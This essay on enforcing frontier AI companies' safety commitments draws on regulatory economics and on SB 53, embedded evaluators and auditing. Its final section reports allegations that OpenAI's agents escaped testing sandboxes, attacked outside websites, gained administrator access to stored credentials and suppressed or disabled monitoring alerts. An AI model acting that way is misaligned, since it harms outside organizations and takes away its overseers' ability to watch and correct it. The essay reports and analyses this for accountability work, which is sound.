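The 3% to 9% effect is real, and inspections are cheap at about $3,400 each. But it is unclear how much of the effect is deterrence, because an inspector who points out an unguarded machine can prevent an injury even if the employer doesn't know about fines.

Targeting turned out to be crucial in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator there to double the rate of inspection for a group of factories, on condition that the extra visits went to factories in the group at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits that the regulator's staff had chosen themselves. From a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of the factories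 normally received less than one inspection a year while the suspected worst might receive ten, and that inspections chosen by the regulator cut three times as much pollution as the same number of random ones. (This is also exactly the pattern that would make inspections look harmful in a simple correlation.)

Because the extra inspectors went to factories chosen at random, doubling the number of inspections did not double the chance of a sanction for the factories that mattered.

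### A fine on a neighbour

American paper mills are nearly the opposite case, because regulators hardly needed inspections to learn about violations. Large mills have to report their discharges every month and compare them with their permit limits, and employees who falsify the figures risk prison. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large mills in 23 jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. Just under half of the mills exceeded their limits at least once, and in an average month slightly more than 2% were in violation. The authorities knew about these violations but punished few of them. Only eight of the 23 jurisdictions imposed any fines for the two pollutants studied.

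The violation rate among a state's mills fell by about two thirds in the year after one additional fine. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, so the effect was mostly general deterrence. An additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine, and formal orders and notices without a monetary penalty had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward's companion article, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, reports that even mills already well within their limits cut their discharges further when the regulator fined another mill.

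This study was observational, and a regulator that starts issuing fines may also be getting stricter in other ways. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs that mills had responded by lying about their discharges and found none. Mills reported about the same discharges whether or not an inspector was present.

Fines had more effect than inspections, but this is better evidence that the mills were unsure whether they would be punished than that severity matters more than certainty. The mills could already assume that the regulator would find out about violations. They did not know whether it would act, and they could learn this from a fine on a neighbouring mill. Street crime is different because an offender who escapes the police usually escapes punishment altogether.

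Whether poor detection or poor enforcement lets an AI company avoid sanctions depends on the commitment it breaks. The problem with xAI's lying score was enforcement, so another inspector would not have helped. Google's unpublished evaluations of Deep Think were a detection problem.

### When the threat is weak

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) compares the effects of certainty and severity directly, which none of the studies above does. It uses data on wastewater from American chemical plants, and Earnhart and Friesen describe it as the first systematic comparison in environmental protection. They find that when certainty and severity are both high, each reduces pollution, and certainty reduces it more. This finding is the most direct support for the second premise from any study of companies. When both are low, however, raising either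 one is counterproductive.

A 2014 draft by Earnhart and Friesen measures certainty by how often federal authorities imposed costly sanctions, and severity by the average size of those sanctions. It estimates specific and general deterrence separately. Its main sample consists of 23,193 monthly observations from 406 plants between 1996 and 2001.

The finding that certainty is the stronger deterrent applies to a fairly small part of the data, where enforcement was unusually tough. More frequent sanctions on other plants went with significantly more pollution in 70% of the observations and significantly less in only 10%. Larger sanctions on other plants went with less pollution in 31% and never with significantly more. Severity was therefore the better general deterrent under the enforcement these plants actually faced. However, larger sanctions on a plant itself went with more pollution at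 that plant in almost 99% of the observations.

This study should not carry too much weight. Only one of the draft's three ways of measuring the two components shows any effects, and the average plant discharged less than a third of what its permit allowed, so most of the extra pollution was legal. But the draft did predict that weak enforcement might backfire, because a small penalty can weaken a manager's wish to obey the law without creating much fear to replace it. It also suggests that after another plant is fined, managers may conclude that the danger to their own has passed.

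*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) is the classic demonstration of the first mechanism. In its experiment, six of ten Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see the extra time as something they could buy.

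A company weighing a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars may feel little guilt that a fine could relieve. Still, people inside the company who want to keep a commitment often have little to appeal to except that the company gave its word. A small fixed fine lets their opponents argue that breaking the commitment now has a price and the company can afford it.

Laboratory evidence points the other way from the street-crime research. In an experiment, Friesen (2012) found that raising the severity of a penalty deterred people more than an equivalent rise in its probability. The results may differ because experimenters usually tell their subjects the exact odds, and cautious people who know the odds will worry most about a large loss, while real offenders have to guess the odds. Seeing a police officer on the corner or hearing of a fine on a nearby mill probably changes that guess more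 than an amendment to the maximum penalty does. If this is right, certainty seems to matter more outside the laboratory partly because people notice enforcement more than changes in the maximum penalty.

### What managers believe

*How to Punish a Corporation*, van Rooij and Fine's review for a general audience of research on corporate offenders, reports that managers tend not to know how the law is enforced, how likely punishment is or how severe it would be. They also fail to recognise major enforcement cases. Van Rooij and Fine still recommend putting certainty of punishment first. They suggest that some studies found no effect because punishment was too rare to reach the level at which it starts to deter, but they warn that companies can hide violations and that more enforcement can lead to more evasion. Penalties can also be less severe in practice than on paper. Several US agencies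 collect well under half of the fines they impose, and van Rooij and Fine put the Justice Department's share at 4%.

Because beliefs are hard to observe, some researchers ask people in business about hypothetical cases. Earnhart and Friesen did this in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (2012) with professionals who manage compliance with the US Clean Water Act. A better-known example is Paternoster and Simpson's *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996). Their respondents, mostly business students, said how likely they would be to act like a manager in a story who fixed prices, paid a bribe, manipulated sales figures or broke pollution limits. The threat of punishment and disgrace influenced respondents with weaker scruples but hardly affected those who thought the act was seriously wrong.

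People's answers about an imaginary bribe may not match what they would do with a quarterly target to meet, and the Campbell review found stronger effects when researchers relied on such answers. The finding still suggests that, in AI companies, a threat matters most to the decision-makers who feel least bound by the commitment. A fine changes little if everyone involved already believes that releasing an untested model would be wrong, but it may be the only reason left to keep a testing promise that the chief executive sees as an obsolete formality.

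### From many plants to a few companies

Almost all of this literature concerns large numbers of similar businesses that repeatedly face the same modest decision. The federal workplace safety regulator covers about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could place staff inside every one, which would largely eliminate the targeting problem that spoiled the extra inspections in India.

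Poor information would still be a problem, however. Duflo and colleagues found that even a regulator in India that targeted factories well lacked good information about their emissions. An inspector at an AI company has to judge whether a test was thorough enough or a safeguard strong enough, often against a commitment that can be read in more than one way. The paper mills had a numerical limit, a standard way to measure against it and a legal duty to report the result. Without these, there is no reason to expect one fine to reduce violations by two thirds, because other companies could not tell what the fine was for.

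The evidence applies best to commitments that resemble a discharge report, such as publishing a model card with every release, reporting an incident within a set time, or running a listed set of tests. These duties come up several times a year, and outsiders can often check them against a date or a number. A visible penalty for one company would probably make the others more careful about such duties, provided the penalty isn't negligible.

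Decisions about whether to delay or withhold a major model are different because they are rare, involve enormous sums and vary from case to case. With so few companies, rivals could learn more from the first serious sanction than a paper mill learns from its fiftieth fine, since they know so little about what a regulator will do. They could also learn less, because each can find some way in which its own case differs. No statistical study will settle this soon. Shimshack and Ward had nine years of monthly data on 217 mills, whereas the number of court judgments against AI companies for breaking a safety framework is still too small to average.

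The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. A 9% reduction in injuries across thousands of workplaces is a good result for a regulator because it spares many people from harm. But if a sanction made a company 9% less likely to release a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, the company would probably still release it. To prevent such a release, outsiders need a threat that works nearly every time, and no measure in these studies of companies came close to that reliability.

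The chemical plants responded badly to extra enforcement when enforcement was both infrequent and mild, which roughly describes what AI companies have faced so far. The mechanism may not carry over to AI companies, since a plant manager resenting a petty fine is very different from a board deciding what to do with a flagship model. But a regulator that started with a series of small, well-publicised fines, on the theory that certainty matters most, would recreate the conditions under which extra enforcement worked worst.

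## How a broken commitment comes to light

In the invented example of the $200 million delay, outsiders noticed half of all violations. Real detection rates probably range from nearly 100% for some promises to nearly zero for others. If outsiders noticed only one violation in ten and the other three steps stayed the same, the probability of a sanction would drop to 0.75%, and the fine would have to reach about $27 billion to outweigh the gain. So when outsiders can rarely check a promise, a bigger fine is a poor substitute for better detection.

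### Who can check what

Anyone can check a publication date or compare a published score with a published limit. The Midas Project's allegations come largely from such checks. They cannot show whether a company ran tests that it did not publish, as the case of Google's Deep Think illustrates.

Other promises concern work a company does before publishing anything, such as running certain tests properly and drawing a fair conclusion from them. Checking these usually takes access to internal material. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument using non-public documents and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing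 answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. An ordinary reader could have criticized the survey's size but would probably not have spotted the miscounted answer.

The hardest promises to check are about what happens inside the company before any product exists, including how staff use an unreleased model, whether monitoring reaches every place it runs, and how well the company protects the model's weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use, often long before release, and that many depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught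 the Hugging Face incident, which happened during development.

Security commitments are even harder to check from outside, because a company that neglected its controls but avoided a breach by luck looks the same as one that maintained them. Wang and colleagues found less public evidence on security than on any other commitment they examined. Promises about internal use and security matter a great deal for the gravest risks, but by default only a company's own staff can tell whether it is keeping them.

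### What employees may report

SB 53 gives some of those staff legal protection. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from reporting certain problems, or retaliate against those who do. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a violation might not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency.

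To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The second ground is more useful here because departing from a published framework is itself a violation, so an employee can report a skipped test without having to argue that anyone is in danger. But this protection extends only to the documents the law covers. It would not obviously help an employee who reports a breach of a chief executive's pledge, or of a policy like the one Gallagher says Anthropic keeps outside the law's reach.

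The employee is protected when reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not when reporting to journalists, campaigners or outside evaluators. A protected report can therefore lead to a lawsuit but not directly to bad publicity. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. This may fix problems early, but it doesn't help outsiders detect them unless the employee loses patience and goes to the state. An employee will also find it hard to stay anonymous if only a dozen people knew about the decision.

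*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three of the channels the European Union has opened for reporting violations. Any person or company can complain to the EU's AI Office about a suspected violation within its remit. Businesses that build on a model can report its developer for shortcomings in documentation, copyright policy or security, and people who work with AI developers have a separate, confidential whistleblowing tool. These channels only work if someone who knows of a violation decides to report it. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to be more active.

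### Reports the law requires

Mandatory reporting does not rely on someone being brave enough to speak out. Under SB 53, a developer must tell California's emergency services agency about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to Morrison Foerster. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, by default every three months. This gives the state some information about internal use, which outsiders otherwise know very little about, although the companies write the summaries themselves.

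The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it subverts the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. So if a company broke its promise to protect its most dangerous model and a thief copied it, the company might not have to report the theft. The reporting period also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring will have less to report than a careful one. The public sees only anonymized summaries of the reports, which limits what rival companies can learn from them.

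### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Their possible tasks, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), include verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. Such evaluators could check many of the promises that only staff can check now.

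METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR's terms with Anthropic have since improved somewhat. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can still require redactions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants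 s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto the findings.

OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The fullest accounts of their terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For comparison, the first column of the table describes the assessment of Anthropic that METR began before the October announcement and published in November.

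| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert safety controls in training, testing or internal use | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Effort | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
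| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; free discussion only with pre-approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | METR controls its conclusions | Two reports; what staff say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
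| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators may tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scopes of the other two assessments at OpenAI. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

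OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may well do so, since Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. The shortfall was easy to find because the assessors had insisted on the right to describe the terms they worked under.

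The limits on publication matter more than the missing Slack account. Transluce can examine an internal-only model, but it can report its findings only to OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even though such models are among the subjects on which the public most needs outside reporting. Apollo may publish on internal use, but if an employee tells it that the company skipped a safeguard, it has to find independent proof or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so, and the refusal might itself be revealing.

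None of these assessments is about the security of model weights, and none sets out to compare a company's conduct with its framework clause by clause. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that such a comparison would achieve much at present. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are far too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. She is probably right about those claims, but an evaluator with access to the records could check in an afternoon whether a company ran a listed test before a release.

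### What METR found in Anthropic's report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company considered this more likely too high than too low, but a figure above two still seemed plausible to it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

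Anthropic's framework has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed it. This was not a clear breach, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But Anthropic's public report suggested that the models had not crossed the threshold, and nobody could have discovered from the published text that they might have.

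METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how incomplete this kind of detection remains. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate either. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A committee of British MPs asked for the missing material. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White declined on the company's behalf, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

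Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing how to speed up AI research could make AI less safe. Even so, a court or regulator needs evidence, not just the opinion of a trustworthy organization that has seen it. An attorney general might be able to subpoena what METR left out, but California's experience with OpenAI suggests this would be slow.

Some people do not find METR trustworthy enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify a financial auditor, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The worry about ties is fair, but METR's reviews in May and November both publicly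 criticized its host, which a captured evaluator would not usually do.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) borrows a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability requires that others can observe an agent's conduct, that the agent has to justify it to a competent body, and that this body can impose consequences. An embedded evaluator can help observe a company's conduct and ask awkward questions, but someone else has to impose the consequences.

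### Auditors whom the company chooses

The White House accord of September 2026 would extend outside checks to all six of its signatories. Administration officials met the signatories, including xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that the White House is considering whether to make its voluntary commitments binding.

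An auditor who starts in December will therefore have no agreed minimum standard to apply for the first month. It is also unclear what will count as an audit. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and one of these assessments is a six-week pilot on terms that OpenAI largely controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. A field experiment in India is directly relevant to it.

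In the state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to put a random 233 of 473 factories under different rules for two years. The regulator's side assigned these factories their auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Technicians repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

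Under the old system, auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from finding better auditors. Factories in the reformed group then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

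Because the factories got all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Still, AI evaluation falls short of the full package. The embedded evaluators come closest on payment. METR took no money from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although both companies supply computing resources. Accenture looks less independent, since it makes its living by helping businesses deploy AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The AI companies also choose their evaluators, roughly as the Gujarati factories did before the reform, and individual Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, regardless of who pays them.

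Nobody routinely rechecks an evaluator's work either, and the redactions make it nearly impossible for readers to. A second organization, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could fairly easily repeat a random part of the analysis and publish whether it agreed. This would not work as well as it did in Gujarat, because a chimney has a true level of emissions, while the adequacy of a safeguard is partly a matter of opinion. It should work well enough for questions of fact, such as whether a test took place and what the score was.

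The factories also cleaned up because a regulator that could close them was reading the reports. Under the accord, auditors do not report to anyone with that kind of power.

### Punishing the company that looked

All these channels could backfire. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. An attorney general looking for an easy case could start with that disclosure. California's complaint against OpenAI already relies on the company's admissions of how often it lost control of its agents. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. If punishment falls mainly on failures that companies find and disclose, they will look for fewer problems and write less down, and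 outsiders will know less than before.

Invented numbers can again illustrate the incentive. Suppose a company thinks there is a one in five chance that its monitoring has missed a serious failure. If there is a failure and the company does not look for it, the chance of a $1.5 billion fine is 3.75%, so the expected sanction is $56 million. If the company looks and finds the failure, its own records raise the chance of a fine to 30% and the expected sanction to $450 million. Given the one in five chance of a failure, looking adds about $79 million to the company's expected fines, on top of the cost of the work. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in 1994 that a higher penalty for corporate crime can lead a company to police itself less when it is liable for whatever it uncovers.

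Now suppose that a company that finds and reports such a failure pays a fixed $20 million. Looking for failures then saves the company about $7 million on average. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell and also published in 1994, sets out the underlying theory. A violator who stays silent expects to pay p × S, the chance of being caught times the penalty. If the authority charges violators who confess slightly less than that, they will confess, and the law will deter about as much as before because they still pay nearly as much. The authority also saves the cost of catching them.

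Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it. The agency can still recover what the company gained from the violation, and it excludes repeat offences and violations that caused serious harm. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's first study of the scheme, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Their second, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance. Because these facilities had chosen to report, some might have improved anyway.

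Cartels supply the most famous record. The US Justice Department had offered leniency to price-fixers who confessed since 1978 and received about one application a year. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation had begun, and applications rose to roughly one a month. Nathan Miller examined 20 years of cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, published in 2009. The number of cartels discovered jumped after the reform and then fell below its old level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. (Nobody can count the cartels that were never discovered, so this is an inference.)

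This experience answers the objection for honest mistakes, such as a filter that failed unnoticed, but a discount for confessing can deter deliberate violations only if outsiders are likely to reveal them anyway. In the example of the delayed model, a company that stays silent expects to pay $56 million, so it won't confess if confessing costs more than that. Since it gained $200 million by breaking its promise, it could confess the next morning and still keep most of the gain. If outsiders could notice and prove every violation, the expected sanction would be $225 million. A $220 million penalty for confessing would then be low enough to attract the company and high enough to wipe out its gain.

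In a cartel, each member has to worry that another will report first to get immunity. An AI company that breaks its own promise usually has no co-conspirator who could report it, but it does have employees who might go to the attorney general and, increasingly, evaluators working on site. The more likely these people are to report a violation, the more the company gains by reporting it first. SB 53 offers no fixed reward for self-reporting. The law ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so an attorney general could be lenient with a company that reported itself, but the company's lawyers cannot count on this when they decide whether to look for violations.

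## Penalties and court orders under US state law

Evaluators and whistleblowers can expose a broken commitment, but punishing it takes legal power. In the United States, state attorneys general have mostly taken on this role. California Attorney General Rob Bonta can enforce SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, or sue under much older laws against deceptive business practices and public nuisances. In November 2026, he sued OpenAI under the older laws.

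### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall only on those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

1. Write and publish a safety framework. Among other things, this has to explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it secures its model weights and how it manages the dangers of using a model internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
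2. Follow the framework.
3. Publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and saying how far outsiders took part in them.
4. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The Act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, says of the companies in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company may rewrite its rules but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

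A large developer that breaks one of these duties, or fails to report a safety incident, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, not customers, campaigners, or the local prosecutors who help enforce many other California laws. The penalty section provides only for money, so it does not let a court stop a release.

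Even the smallest company with these duties takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Whether a fine of that size can deter depends on the duty. Publishing a report on time costs little, so $1 million plus some embarrassment may be enough to make a company do it. Finishing a test that delays a major model costs much more. In the hypothetical example where the delay cost $200 million, the state would have to prove 200 violations and collect the maximum for each to cancel the gain from skipping the test, even if the company was certain to be caught. The Act doesn't say how to count violations. A court might treat one skipped test as one violation, or it might count a separate violation for every day the company kept the model on the market.

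Leaving enforcement to one office also affects the certainty of a sanction. The third step between a violation and a sanction is an authority's decision to act. Under SB 53, a single elected official makes that decision, and must also enforce the state's laws on pollution, housing and health care with the same budget.

New York's attorney general will also be able to bring cases against developers, under the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The bill that legislators had passed that June allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act drops that ban and largely follows SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same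 duty to publish a framework and comply with it. It is stricter than SB 53 in two respects. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, against California's usual 15 days, and the maximum fine rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The Act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, although the attorney general brings the cases.

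The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not cover any of the conduct described here. After that, a company that skips a promised test could face a penalty in both states. A second enforcer should make enforcement more likely, but the two states' maximum fines for a first violation total only $2 million.

### Two allegations and no public case

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the Act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as "confident in our compliance". OpenAI reads the framework more narrowly, as exempting models that cannot work alone for long periods, and said that proxy tests and its own experts had put GPT-5.3-Codex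 in that group. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, so OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, but not a failure to follow the framework. OpenAI could therefore have violated the Act even if it believed its own reading of the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework means, and it is unclear how it would do so. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they are also reluctant to punish anyone under an unclear rule.

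The September allegations are simpler. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, as SB 53 requires. According to Forlini, the framework says that OpenAI will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI is to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier. The Midas Project found no tiers in OpenAI's safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". But the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, a risk that had just become widely known because of OpenAI's own agents.

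OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This does not explain the missing tiers. If OpenAI never assigned them, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have followed the framework but failed to summarize the assessments in its reports, as the Act separately requires. OpenAI may have another explanation. A court would still find this dispute easier to resolve than the one in February, because anyone can check whether a report contains a tier.

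Printing a tier in a report takes almost no effort, but a high tier for loss of control would commit OpenAI to safeguards that might delay a model, and avoiding that delay could be worth a great deal. The state could collect at most $3 million if it treated each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

No public SB 53 case has followed either allegation. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. At the start of October it said that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A confidential inquiry may therefore be under way. But the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied cut their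 pollution after they saw a neighbour fined, and OpenAI's rivals cannot see a confidential inquiry. So far, those rivals have only seen a watchdog publish two detailed accusations and OpenAI deny them, with no visible consequence.

### The case against OpenAI

The state moved faster after the Hugging Face incident. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He announced a formal investigation in early September, and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

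The state's most relevant allegation is that OpenAI's assurances did not match its practice. In the complaint, the California Attorney General says OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes (computing environments closed off from the outside world) strong enough to hold the models. The state alleges that OpenAI instead deliberately left out or removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the allegation closest to a broken safety commitment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for continuous, robust monitoring, and the state says the company failed to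 put it in place.

The complaint presents the incident as one of many. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), it also describes incidents at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Agents also gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI keeps its passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says that some of those agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Boone also reports OpenAI's disclosure in early October, which the complaint uses, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

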